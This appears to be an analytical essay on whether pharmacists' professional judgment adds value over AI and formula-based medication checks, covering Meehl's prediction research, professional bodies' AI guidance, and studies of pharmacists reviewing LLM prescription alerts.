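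An LLM could ask them as well. It could also learn its weights from clinicians without anyone stating them. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues that every override is a labelled preference, because a clinician in a known situation has chosen one action over the one the system recommended. Developers use such comparisons to train language models on human preferences, and the paper proposes using overrides in the same way. However, clinicians make some overrides in haste because the queue is long, rather than from a careful view of what matters to the patient, and a model trained on all overrides would learn from the hasty ones too.

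A pharmacist who weighs a patient's values differs clearly from a fixed threshold, but only in degree from a program that asks patients about their priorities and adjusts its advice. A pharmacist who never asks fails in the same way as the fixed threshold, by applying one set of values to everyone.

### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

Software can give reasons for its recommendations. A rule-based program can display its rule, and an LLM can write a paragraph about a patient's falling weight and weak kidneys. That paragraph may not describe how the model reached its answer, but the Dutch pharmacists who compared their thinking to an automatic pilot had much the same problem. Professional judgment requires a justification that holds up when challenged, and "he now weighs 60 kg, his clearance is about 52, and the label's limit is 1,400 mg" is a good one whether a pharmacist or a program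 writes it.

In Drug Topics' *Q&A* (2026), Diyaben Patel, a clinical pharmacist in Indiana, says that accountability separates supporting a decision from making it. In Patel's view, AI supports a decision when a qualified pharmacist reviews the output, applies it to the specific patient and takes responsibility for the outcome. If the output reaches the patient without meaningful human review, the AI has made the decision. Patel would not let AI make the decision, however good the models get.

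Accountability is the only one of the three differences that would fully remain with a very good LLM, because it depends on how societies assign duties. A regulator can call in the pharmacist a year later, ask why the man got 1,800 mg, and restrict the pharmacist's practice if the answer is poor. The model can generate an explanation, but it has no registration that a regulator could restrict. This difference doesn't show whether the pharmacist or the model makes better decisions. A patient might reasonably prefer a program that makes fewer mistakes, even though only the pharmacist can be disciplined.

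### The case for the formula

The best evidence for preferring the program predates pharmacy computers. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of drawing a conclusion from the same information about a person. An expert can weigh the information (the clinical method), or someone can put it into a formula or table (the statistical method). In practically all of the roughly 20 studies Meehl reviewed, the formula was at least as accurate as the experts.

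One of these studies, from 1941, concerned electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. A researcher listed 30 facts and ratings about each patient, gave them weights chosen by judgment, and added them up. The resulting scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists identified 52%. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Many of the 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions, so the scale depended on clinicians to observe the patients, but it combined those observations better than they did.

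Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies on health and human behaviour. They counted one method as more accurate only when the gap was fairly large, such as 60% correct against 50%. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were more accurate in eight. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used, and more. The clinicians' experience made little or no difference, and the eight studies that favoured them had no obvious feature in common.

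Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that this result is true almost by definition, given how Meehl set up the contest. The question has a few possible answers, the data are machine-readable, both sides get the same data, and the judges of the contest score each side by its average. Suppose that 100 men have the same record as our patient before anyone weighs him, and 30 of them would come to harm on the full dose. A common way to score a prediction is to square the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0, so that lower scores are better. Predicting 30% for every man gives an average score of

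0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

No other single estimate, applied to all 100 men, scores better than 0.21. If a pharmacist is right on average but gives half of the men 10% and the other half 50%, for reasons unrelated to who will be harmed, the average score is 0.25, which is worse. The pharmacist can beat 0.21 only by knowing something that helps to separate the 30 men who will be harmed from the other 70.

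Atherton writes that decision support tools "don't know your patient", a version of the common argument that every patient is unique. Recht quotes a 1952 response to this argument by Austin Bradford Hill, an early advocate of randomised trials. Hill argued that if each patient really were unique, clinicians would have no basis for treatment either, because they also choose treatments by what they have seen happen to other people.

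More recent medical evidence is more favourable to clinicians. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians with models for predicting patients' outcomes. They assessed discrimination, or how well each method ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the chance that a patient who later has the outcome got a higher risk estimate than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the clinicians, and 58 showed no significant difference.

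The models did better on calibration, which is whether about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Only four studies compared calibration, and 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, so none of these findings is settled. But calibration matters a great deal when a decision depends on a risk threshold. A pharmacist who ranks patients perfectly but mistakes every 10% risk for a 30% risk would reduce many doses unnecessarily.

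Meehl's result also covers less of pharmacy than it might seem to, because it concerns formulas that researchers have checked against outcomes. Grove and Meehl warned that a procedure can be mechanical without being statistical, and this is often true of a table of interacting drugs. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* reports that pharmacists rated most of a hospital system's alerts as correct in content but many as irrelevant to the patient. The fact that a parole formula predicted better than some psychiatrists is not evidence that such an alert is right. Meehl's comparison also excludes open questions, such as why a man has stopped eating, and Recht notes that Meehl thought clinicians indispensable for them. Choosing a kidney-dependent dose from two or three options is much closer to the kind of problem where Meehl expected the formula to do better.

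### Broken legs

Meehl allowed for an exception. In Grove and Meehl's version, a formula puts the chance that Professor X will go to the cinema on Friday at 84%. The researcher then learns that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast. Sticking with 84% would be absurd. Such an injury is too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula, but it settles whether he will go.

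Most clinicians who override a formula presumably believe they have found a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula doesn't take into account. Grove and Meehl use arithmetic to show that they usually haven't. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 100 of them. They score the same on the other 900, so the 100 disagreements determine which is more accurate overall. If the clinician were right in 60 of those, the clinician would have 20 more correct predictions than the formula. Since studies show that clinicians rarely outperform formulas, their departures from the formula can't be right more often than wrong.

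The hip cast is a good exception because anyone can confirm that it is there and everyone agrees on what it prevents. Clinicians' exceptions often lack both features, as when a parole board member senses that a prisoner has changed. People also find too many exceptions because they remember when overriding the formula prevented a mistake and forget when it caused one. Grove and Meehl add that many disagreements with the formula involve no special fact, because the expert has weighted the ordinary facts inconsistently. Exceptions like the hip cast could therefore improve the results while the other disagreements hide the benefit. If so, clinicians should keep making exceptions but "set a high threshold" for them. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this.

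Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) come close to such a test in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied bail judges in a large American city who received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and who often overrode the recommendation. Courts can observe misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) only among released defendants, so the researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did worse than if they had flipped a coin.

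The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as the others and overrode it about as often, in similar cases. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cautions that the study covered only 62 judges.

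Angelova and colleagues, who study bail decisions, cite mixed medical evidence on whether departures from guidelines are justified. A 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. Another study found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

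The bail study also qualifies the argument about new facts, because knowing something that the algorithm doesn't helps only people who can tell whether it matters. Pharmacists are probably better placed than judges to tell, because a near-fatal reaction to penicillin, a pregnancy, or an interacting drug that the patient stopped taking three weeks ago is often easy to confirm, and its effect is usually well understood. The man's 16 kg weight loss meets both of Grove and Meehl's conditions, since a pharmacist can confirm it by weighing him and work out its effect from the formula, whereas the impression that he "seems like someone who copes well with side effects" meets neither. A pharmacist who saw a bad fall last week and now wants to cut everyone's gabapentin is making the same mistake as the judges who reacted to somebody else's crime.

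### Paying pharmacists to write their judgment down

Another defence of judgment is that nobody can program it because it is tacit, meaning that people can exercise it without being able to put it into words. The neurologist in Jordan described judgment as including a "gut" feeling shaped by 20 years of seeing similar patients, and said that no algorithm would ever process all of that.

Some employers now pay pharmacists to write down their professional judgment. In *Distilling AI Workforce-Readiness Competencies for U.S. Pharmacists from Job Advertisements*, Malhotra and Cheung (2026) searched for American job advertisements dated between January 2023 and August 2026. Of the 34 they examined, ten explicitly involved AI. Eight came from companies that recruit experts to train or evaluate AI models, one from a university and one from the drug company Novartis. None of the ten was for an ordinary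 job in a community or hospital pharmacy.

Eight of the advertisements asked for someone to evaluate an AI model's answers or reasoning. Tasks included finding errors in doses and interactions, choosing the better of two answers and explaining the choice, writing model answers, and applying scoring criteria. According to Malhotra and Cheung, a defensible model answer has to identify the relevant facts about the patient, recommend something, explain why, address alternatives and uncertainty, and specify monitoring. They describe the work as turning "tacit professional judgment" into explicit products. For our patient, an answer might earn one point for noting that the recorded weight is two years old, another for recalculating the clearance, and none if it leaves the dose at 1,800 mg without comment.

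The study is small. The researchers selected the advertisements purposively, used ChatGPT to help find and code them, and could see only what employers wanted, which may differ from what the pharmacists those employers hired produced. The study still weakens the claim that judgment cannot be written down, at least in particular cases, but it does not show that anyone has captured a pharmacist's judgment in full.

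The profession's own definition of judgment further weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. If pharmacists must be able to justify every decision, they must be able to put their reasons into words for each case. Nobody has managed to write a complete set of rules in advance for everything a patient might reveal, such as slipping trousers. Developers may not need one, because a model can learn from thousands of worked cases and corrections without anyone stating the general rule. Only testing can show whether that learning carries over to unusual patients, and calling the knowledge "tacit" does not settle the question. Malhotra and Cheung see a paradox in pharmacists helping to make AI more capable at tasks that pharmacists have traditionally done. They expect tasks to be redistributed and say that their evidence cannot show whether AI will replace anyone.

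### Accepting and overriding

Overrides show where a pharmacist departed from the software's recommendation, but they seem to be a poor guide to professional judgment. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites research showing that people rely on algorithms too much when their own insight is worth more, and too little when it is worth less. Counting overrides would not reveal either mistake.

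Atherton wrote the column in reply to a pharmacist who had started clicking through an AI system's advice without reading the rationale. Atherton sensibly suggests that pharmacists should be able to say why they agree with a recommendation, and sometimes work through a problem before looking at the answer. Atherton also tells the pharmacist to follow a gut feeling that something doesn't fit, but Grove and Meehl's evidence counts against overriding the system on that feeling alone.

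Suppose the program uses the man's new weight to recommend at most 1,400 mg of gabapentin a day. One pharmacist asks about his pain, learns that he has fallen twice this month, checks the date of his last blood test, and calls the prescriber to agree on the lower dose. That pharmacist has accepted the recommendation and exercised professional judgment. Another pharmacist overrides the recommendation because the man "has always been fine on 1,800". He was fine on that dose when he weighed 76 kg, but his weight has changed, so the override is a failure of judgment even if he never falls again.

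## Why professional bodies treat judgment as a safeguard

Pharmacy bodies in several countries treat pharmacists' judgment as a safeguard against AI's errors, although pharmacists sometimes override software wrongly. These bodies, which range from regulators that can discipline pharmacists to a union that defends them, ask for somewhat different things.

### Who the bodies are and what they ask for

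The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) sets standards for British pharmacists and pharmacies and investigates those who may not have met them. In its April 2026 statement, it holds pharmacists "personally accountable" for their practice even when they use AI. It expects them to understand a tool's limitations, review its outputs for accuracy and bias, and explain to patients how they are using AI in their care. If someone raises a concern, the GPhC may investigate whether a pharmacist failed to use professional judgment properly when using an AI tool. The GPhC does not regulate the tool or assess its clinical safety. Another British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, regulates many healthcare AI products as medical devices.

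The Alberta College of Pharmacy, also a regulator, advises that AI tools "do not replace the requirement that you must make your own decisions". It wants pharmacists to watch for conditions that could compromise their independence.

Under the Pharmaceutical Society of Australia's *Code of ethics for pharmacists* (2026), pharmacists must use AI appropriately and remain accountable for its use. They should also practise only under conditions that uphold their independence and judgment. Although the code comes from a professional society, pharmacists who dispense medicines under Australia's national subsidy scheme are legally required to follow it, and the Pharmacy Board of Australia may refer to it when considering a complaint.

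The International Pharmaceutical Federation (FIP), a global federation of pharmacy organisations, can only make recommendations. In its policy statement *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice*, adopted in August 2025, FIP recommends that governments avoid over-reliance on technology by giving priority to pharmacists' autonomy, professional judgment and clinical oversight (point A.3.3). It also recommends that its member organisations ensure that AI policies preserve that autonomy and judgment (point D.1.5).

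The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) represents pharmacists in hospitals and health systems. Its first statement on AI, *ASHP Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacy*, by Schutz, Olsen and colleagues, came out in 2020. *ASHP statement on artificial intelligence in pharmacy*, by Bastow, Greszler and colleagues, updated it in 2025. According to *Pharmacists Are Critical to Ensure Safe, Ethical Integration of AI* (2025), an opinion article in Pharmacy Times, the new statement emphasises that pharmacists should be ready to override AI when necessary and should demand systems they can understand.

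The Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA) provides British pharmacists with indemnity insurance as part of their membership and has an associated independent trade union, the PDA Union. In August 2026 it published guidance on AI that runs to 15 documents, according to Chemist+Druggist's *PDA releases guidance on AI usage in pharmacies*. The guidance takes a "Professional-in-the-Loop" approach, in which pharmacists must keep active oversight, professional judgment and accountability for any decision that AI may influence (PDA, 2026). The name adapts "human in the loop", the usual term for requiring a person to approve a machine's output before it takes effect. The PDA says it aims neither to promote nor to discourage AI, but it wants closer scrutiny the nearer a system comes to influencing a clinical decision. A program that recommends doses therefore needs more scrutiny than one that forecasts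 stock.

In these statements, "active oversight" could mean that a pharmacist looks at every prescription or audits a sample of those the software has cleared. In the second case, the pharmacist oversees the system but makes no judgment about most of the patients.

### Supervising AI or helping to choose it

The bodies differ most on whether pharmacists should only supervise AI or also help to select and test it. The GPhC expects individual pharmacists to review outputs and leaves it to pharmacy owners and superintendent pharmacists to check that a tool is safe and suitable. An employed pharmacist could therefore meet the standard without helping to select or test a tool that head office bought.

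FIP wants pharmacists to supervise and validate any AI process related to healthcare, work with developers, and help evaluate and implement systems where they practise. ASHP's position is similar. Malhotra and Cheung describe it as giving pharmacists active roles in the design, implementation, validation, governance and surveillance of AI. Before the 2025 statement, ASHP (2024) already had a policy calling for the pharmacy workforce to take part in decisions about AI.

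The PDA and the PSA fall in between. The PDA expects pharmacists to know what approval process a tool went through before deployment, which is less demanding than taking part in it. The PSA's code requires pharmacists to recognise the limitations of the systems they work within and to address them or push for improvements. These differences may partly reflect where pharmacists work. A hospital pharmacist can join the committee that chooses a program, but a locum at a pharmacy chain usually has to use whatever is already installed.

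A pharmacist who reviews a program's recommendations one at a time can catch a misplaced zero, but a consistent bias is much easier to find by testing the system. Suppose the program recommends doses that are slightly too high for patients over 80. The pharmacist may find each dose defensible, because the excess is small enough that a competent colleague might choose the same dose. The pattern shows up only when someone compares several hundred recommendations with what happened to the patients.

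*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a proposal for governing AI in prescribing, argues that health systems cannot transfer responsibility to individual pharmacists without giving them authority over selecting, implementing, restricting and suspending the software. It would also give pharmacists who oversee AI access to performance data and incident reports. On this view, a pharmacist who takes the blame for the errors of a system they do not control is more a "liability sink" than a safeguard.

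### The argument in five premises

None of these bodies sets out its argument step by step, but most of their statements fit the following reconstruction.

1. AI makes errors that matter to patients. FIP mentions fabricated information, bias, a lack of contextual understanding, and an inability to verify outputs.
2. A pharmacist can catch enough of these errors. The GPhC assumes this when it expects pharmacists to review outputs for accuracy, and FIP when it tells them to validate AI processes.
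3. The pharmacist will examine the case independently. The PDA requires decisions to be "independently justified", and FIP warns against over-reliance.
4. The pharmacist has the power to act on the result. ASHP's readiness to override is useless if the software does not allow it.
5. A named person must answer for the decision. The PDA holds that AI cannot take responsibility, and the PSA's code defines accountability as something that nobody can delegate.

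The bodies conclude that AI should not replace the pharmacist's judgment.

A single prescription shows how some of the premises can hold while others fail. Methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis at a low dose once a week, and the same dose taken every day can kill. An LLM might review a prescription with daily directions and flag no problem. The error matters, and nearly any pharmacist who read the directions would recognise it. But a pharmacist with 200 prescriptions waiting may see that the LLM flagged nothing and read no further. Another may spot the mistake only after a robot in a different building has posted the tablets. If the patient dies, an inquiry can identify the pharmacist who was responsible that day, even if that pharmacist had no real chance to prevent the death.

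Each premise therefore needs its own evidence. Records of errors and their consequences are relevant to the first, and the second needs experiments in which pharmacists check outputs that contain known mistakes. Evidence on whether pharmacists examine cases independently should come from how they behave under ordinary workloads, especially when the software is wrong. Their power to act depends on software settings, employment and law. The claim that a named person is needed is partly moral, so experiments alone cannot settle it.

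The chances of preventing harm also multiply, so a safeguard can be weak even when each part looks strong. Suppose that software makes 50 dangerous errors in 10,000 prescriptions. Pharmacists independently examine 80% of the affected prescriptions, recognise the error in 75% of those, and have the power to stop the medicine in 90% of the cases they recognise. The number of errors they stop is

50 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 27.

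The other 23 reach patients. The percentages are invented, but they show why it isn't enough to establish that pharmacists are good at recognising errors. A full account would also subtract any harm pharmacists do by overriding correct outputs.

This calculation leaves out accountability, which might make pharmacists more careful and so raise the 80%. But people might want someone to answer for a decision even if that person had never prevented an error. The premise that a named person should be accountable also doesn't establish that this person should be the pharmacist, rather than the pharmacy's owner or the head of the company that made the software.

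### How much is known about the harm

*The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in Pharmacy* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of the first premise so far. In March 2025, Zhang and colleagues searched four databases for papers on AI in pharmacy practice that mentioned any actual or possible harm to patients. They screened almost 12,000 titles and abstracts and assessed the full text of 1,733 papers. Only 265 of these discussed risks to patients; 181 did so in no more than two sentences, and 18 spent at least half their length on risk. The risks were theoretical, and Zhang and colleagues found no details of actual harm.

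Comparing 265 with 1,733 slightly exaggerates the neglect, because Zhang and colleagues excluded 595 of the papers that were not about pharmacy practice, did not discuss an AI tool, were not in English, or were unavailable. The 265 papers that discussed risk are 23% of the remaining 1,138, rather than 15% of the full set. This is still low for a literature about tools that help to choose people's medicines.

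Inaccuracy was the most common concern, raised in 196 of the included publications, and made-up information from LLMs was a frequent example. Data security came up in 121 and bias in 120. A pharmacist's judgment about a patient does little to prevent a data leak, so only some of these risks support the bodies' argument. Many publications mentioned risks without explaining how they could hurt anyone. One of the more specific examples concerned ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure. A model given only a patient's current reading can't be used to determine whether the patient's blood pressure is normal because of the drug or was normal without it.

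The lack of recorded harm does not show that AI is safe, because the review can't establish the reason for it. Many of these tools require a pharmacist to approve the output, so pharmacists may have caught the errors, which would support the professional bodies' case. Few people may have looked for harm, or there may have been little to find. The review also left out simple automation and papers that did not explicitly discuss negative effects on patients, so a study that only measured how often a model got doses wrong might not have qualified.

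The evidence is also becoming outdated quickly. About half of the included publications date from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues say that the literature on AI and pharmacy practice has doubled in the past year. Their example of weak arithmetic, that many models cannot count the Rs in "strawberry", was out of date when the review appeared. Older LLMs' mistakes show that fluent text can be wrong, but they don't reliably show how often current models make mistakes.

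Even a measured error rate doesn't show whether the errors matter. The opinion article in Pharmacy Times praises a tool at UCSF Health, a Californian hospital group, that processed more than 19,000 faxes in its first month with 99.5% accuracy, which implies about 95 errors. Some might have delayed a patient's medicine and others might have taken a technician ten seconds to fix, but the article gives only the accuracy figure.

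In 2023, the PDA warned that pharmacy systems that carry out clinical checks could harm patients, and said that practising pharmacists had described how automation affected safety, according to Pharmacy Business' *PDA welcomes government's move to regulate AI systems used in pharmacy*. Such reports are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show how common the problems are, because nobody counts the prescriptions that went smoothly. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* argues that simulated cases and past records can't determine whether a system reduces harm, and calls for testing it where staff will use it.

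AI makes errors, and some would surely hurt patients if nobody intervened. The rate is unknown. A precaution can be reasonable before anyone has measured the danger, and few patients would want regulators to wait for deaths. But the rate matters when deciding how much time pharmacists should spend checking software instead of counselling patients or calling prescribers. Zhang and colleagues point out that failing to use a helpful tool is also a risk.

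The professional bodies have contributed little on this point. Zhang and colleagues also searched the websites of seven pharmacy organisations, including FIP and ASHP, and found 72 reports on AI. They could not access ten of these, and 55 of the other 62 discussed no risks to patients. The seven did not include the GPhC or the PDA, but the result is still awkward for a profession that presents itself as the safeguard.

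### What pharmacists themselves report

The Royal College of Pharmacy, a British professional body, surveyed pharmacists about AI in March 2026. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice* (2026), 74% of the 141 respondents said some elements of AI tools concerned them, and 49% felt positive about using AI in pharmacy practice. Since 104 people were concerned and 69 were positive, at least 32 must have been both, so concern about AI does not imply opposition to it.

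Among the concerned respondents, 92% worried about errors and false information, and 72% about a lack of education or training. Almost two-thirds of all respondents had used AI at work, mostly for administrative tasks. Only 37% of these users had used it to check for interactions or contraindications. That figure may be too low if respondents didn't count alerts built into their ordinary software as AI. The PDA worries that pharmacists rely on outputs without realising that AI contributed to them.

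The survey has serious limits as evidence about the profession. The College acknowledges that people with strong views may be over-represented because respondents chose to take part. More than half worked in hospitals, and only three people (2.1%) worked in community pharmacy. Community pharmacy is where pharmacists encounter systems such as Titan.X, which can clear prescriptions without showing them to a pharmacist. The survey also recorded opinions about errors, not actual errors.

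The College supports AI that will "enhance, not replace" pharmacists' expertise and judgment. *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance* (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026) quotes the College's president, Tase Oputu, as saying that pharmacists need to understand when professional judgment should "take precedence". This is a sensible aim, but those occasions are hard to recognise.

### A profession defending its own work

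A sceptic could reply that one would expect pharmacists' organisations to conclude that pharmacists are indispensable. FIP lists workforce displacement among the unintended consequences that governments should manage, and asks them to protect pharmacists' autonomy as well as their judgment. The opinion article in Pharmacy Times argues that pharmacists need "a seat at the table" and promotes ASHP's own training certificate in AI. The PDA has an interest in its members' jobs and insurance claims.

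Pharmacies also have money at stake. Chemist+Druggist's *AI and automation in pharmacy* reports a survey in which one reader called it risky to rely on AI for final checks and clinical decisions, while others feared that automated services would mean fewer people visiting pharmacies, and so fewer paying customers. In July 2026 a British company, MedPal AI, opened one such service, a robotic centre that can supply more than 300,000 prescription items a month.

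Researchers studying AI regulation in pharmacy sometimes mention the interests of patients and the profession together. Gregory and Austin (2025), in *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmacy Practice*, interviewed 12 Canadian and American regulators and described AI adoption principles as a safeguard for "both patients and the profession". *Guidance for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Community Pharmacy Practice*, a study of pharmacists in Ontario, calls for work on protecting the interests of patients, pharmacists and the profession. These interests often coincide, but they would conflict if a program cleared repeat prescriptions more safely than pharmacists do, because patients would benefit from a change that took work away from pharmacists.

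The GPhC also treats professional judgment as a safeguard, which carries some weight because its role is to protect the public. But it can discipline pharmacists and inspect pharmacies, and it has no power over AI products. This gives it a reason of its own to look for safety in people's conduct, even if better software would prevent more errors.

The professional bodies' willingness to accept burdens is weaker evidence against self-interest than it looks, because responsibility also helps to justify a profession's exclusive rights. Pharmacists would have to review outputs, keep up their training and face investigation when something goes wrong, whereas a group that only wanted an easy life would rather let the manufacturer take the blame. FIP accepts that AI will make some of pharmacists' present tasks redundant, but its examples are data entry, billing, scheduling and documentation, which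 are easy to give up for a profession whose claim to exclusive rights rests on clinical judgment.

Patients may have their own reasons for wanting a pharmacist. The Pharmaceutical Journal also reports a survey of adult patients in 20 European countries, in which 38% were concerned about losing human interaction in an AI-driven system and 18% wanted no AI in their care at all. But these answers are about healthcare in general, and someone who likes talking to a pharmacist might still be happy for software to check a repeat prescription.

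The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that a motive doesn't make an argument false. A pharmacist who warns about a faulty dosing program may be protecting a job and still be right about the program. Self-interest is a good reason not to take the professional bodies' assurances on trust, but other people can test most of their premises.

Neither the GPhC's statement nor FIP's gives a level of accuracy at which software could do a clinical check without a pharmacist. If the two bodies want pharmacists' judgment in order to prevent errors, they should be able to describe results that would change their minds. They don't need such a threshold if their only reason is to have someone to hold accountable.

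## Whether a pharmacist's review makes AI more accurate

If regulators want pharmacists' judgment in order to prevent errors, a pharmacist working with AI should make fewer errors than the AI would alone. But most studies compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't, which shows whether the AI helps the clinician. To find out whether a clinician's review makes the AI more accurate, researchers also have to score the AI by itself on the same cases.

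### 213 prescriptions in Shanghai

Liu and colleagues ran the LLM for all these comparisons on their hospital's own server. They used a compressed version of Qwen3-14B, a small model by current standards, on consumer-grade hardware. They took a random sample of 213 outpatient prescriptions from October and November 2025 and split it into two batches. Two junior pharmacists, with one to two years' experience, each reviewed one batch unaided and, two weeks later, the other with the LLM's comments, so each prescription had one unaided and one assisted review by different people.

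The senior pharmacists who set the reference standard did not see any of these reviews. They found problems in 62 of the prescriptions. The drug did not match the diagnosis in 51, the dose was wrong in 11, and 5 duplicated a treatment. A few had more than one problem.

| | Pharmacist alone | LLM alone | Pharmacist with LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, out of 62 | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| Sound prescriptions left unflagged, out of 151 | 142 | 136 | 146 |
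| Correct overall, out of 213 | 176 (82.6%) | 198 (93.0%) | 207 (97.2%) |

The LLM caught all 62 problems but also raised 15 false alarms. The pharmacists accepted 66 of these 77 alerts and overrode 11. Ten of the overrides removed false alarms and the other dismissed a real problem, so the team got 207 results correct, compared with 198 for the LLM alone. If each override had been a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur about once in 85 tries, so the pharmacists' judgment probably helped.

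Pharmacists who scored 82.6% could improve the results of an LLM that scored 93.0%, probably because finding a problem is a different task from assessing one already reported. Unaided, the pharmacists often missed problems but rarely objected to a sound prescription. They wrongly flagged nine of the 151 sound prescriptions, while the LLM flagged 15. Since the LLM missed no problems, the team mainly needed the pharmacists' skill at recognizing sound prescriptions. The pharmacists also worked faster with the LLM's help, averaging 1.12 minutes per prescription instead of 2.33.

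The senior pharmacists later re-examined the disputed cases and decided that three prescriptions they had passed did have problems. Both the unaided and the assisted reviews had flagged all three. The LLM must have flagged them too, because every false alarm left in the team's results was an LLM alert that a pharmacist had accepted. The correction therefore raises the team's accuracy to 98.6% and the LLM's to 94.4%, and the gap between them is still nine prescriptions.

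Accuracy gives equal weight to false alarms and missed problems, though they are seldom equally bad. The pharmacists removed ten false alarms and added one miss, so their review did more good than harm only if a miss is less than ten times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm might lead to a phone call and an hour's delay. Ten such calls would be well worth making to catch methotrexate prescribed daily instead of weekly, but hard to justify for a vitamin that doesn't match the diagnosis. The pharmacist who reviewed the missed prescription unaided also missed the problem, so it may have been subtle.

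### What the LLM did not miss

The LLM missed none of the 62 problems, so the pharmacists' ability to catch problems it missed was not tested. Catching missed problems is the most important function of a safeguard, because they can reach the patient unnoticed, while a false alarm at least prompts someone to look.

The pharmacists could add their own findings, but when working with the LLM they flagged none of the 136 prescriptions it had passed. This was correct, since all 136 were sound, but a pharmacist who had not read them would have got the same result. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may rely on the alerts and under-check prescriptions without them. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself.

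The LLM caught all 62 problems in the sample, but it could still miss a fair number in practice, because the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 94%. The researchers sampled one prescription in a thousand, which implies about 213,000 over the two months. If 29% of those had problems and the LLM missed 5% of them, it would miss about 3,100.

Without the package inserts in its prompt, the LLM produced hallucinations, statements that contradict the insert or established guidance, on 42 of the 213 prescriptions. With the inserts, it did so on ten, and eight of those ten concerned drug interactions. The sample contained no clinically significant interaction and no confirmed contraindication, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the pharmacists would handle an invented interaction or a real one that the LLM missed.

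### Alerts when real problems are rare

In the Shanghai sample, 29% of prescriptions had a problem, which Liu and colleagues think may be higher than in many clinics. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the LLM would produce these results for every 1,000 prescriptions:

| Share with a real problem | Correct alerts | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 290 | 71 | 80% |
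| 10% | 100 | 89 | 53% |
| 5% | 50 | 94 | 35% |
| 1% | 10 | 98 | 9% |

False alarms increase only slightly down the table, while correct alerts fall sharply. A pharmacist therefore mostly confirms alerts at 29%, but at 5% mostly dismisses them and has to notice the one in three that is correct.

Review would become more valuable as problems became rarer if pharmacists kept performing as they did in Shanghai, where they dismissed two-thirds of the false alarms and one in 62 of the correct alerts. At a prevalence of 5%, those rates would remove about 63 false alarms per 1,000 prescriptions and add less than one miss, a much better ratio than ten false alarms removed for each miss added. But pharmacists may read an alert less carefully after dismissing five in a row. If they dismissed one correct alert in five, they would add ten misses per 1,000 prescriptions, and the ratio would be about six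 to one.

Because problems are rare, looking for the ones the LLM misses also takes a lot of time. Suppose it checks 10,000 prescriptions, 5% of which have problems, and catches 95% of the problems. It misses 25, all among the roughly 8,600 prescriptions it passes. If pharmacists read all of those at the speed and accuracy of the unaided reviews in Shanghai, they would spend about 333 hours, find about 14 of the 25 problems and raise about 510 false alarms. That is 24 hours of work for each problem found. The time would be well spent if the LLM's misses included fatal doses, but hard to justify if they were mostly paperwork errors. More experienced pharmacists would presumably do better.

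The rate of problems depends on what the checker is looking for, and it is not always low. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) looked at patients' whole records instead of single prescriptions. It estimated that 41.5% of adults in one English region had a medication issue that needed action, and that 90% of its LLM's alerts would be right.

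### A weaker LLM as co-pilot

The more errors an LLM misses, the more there are for pharmacists to catch. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, at two Singapore hospitals. Six pharmacists, two with more than ten years' experience, reviewed 40 cases of invented hospital patients, who typically had 13 medication orders each. The cases contained 91 errors adapted from hospital error reports. Each pharmacist reviewed some cases alone and others with the model's output. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the right medicine and problem, proposed an acceptable action and posed no significant risk to the patient. This standard is much harder to meet than flagging a prescription as unsuitable.

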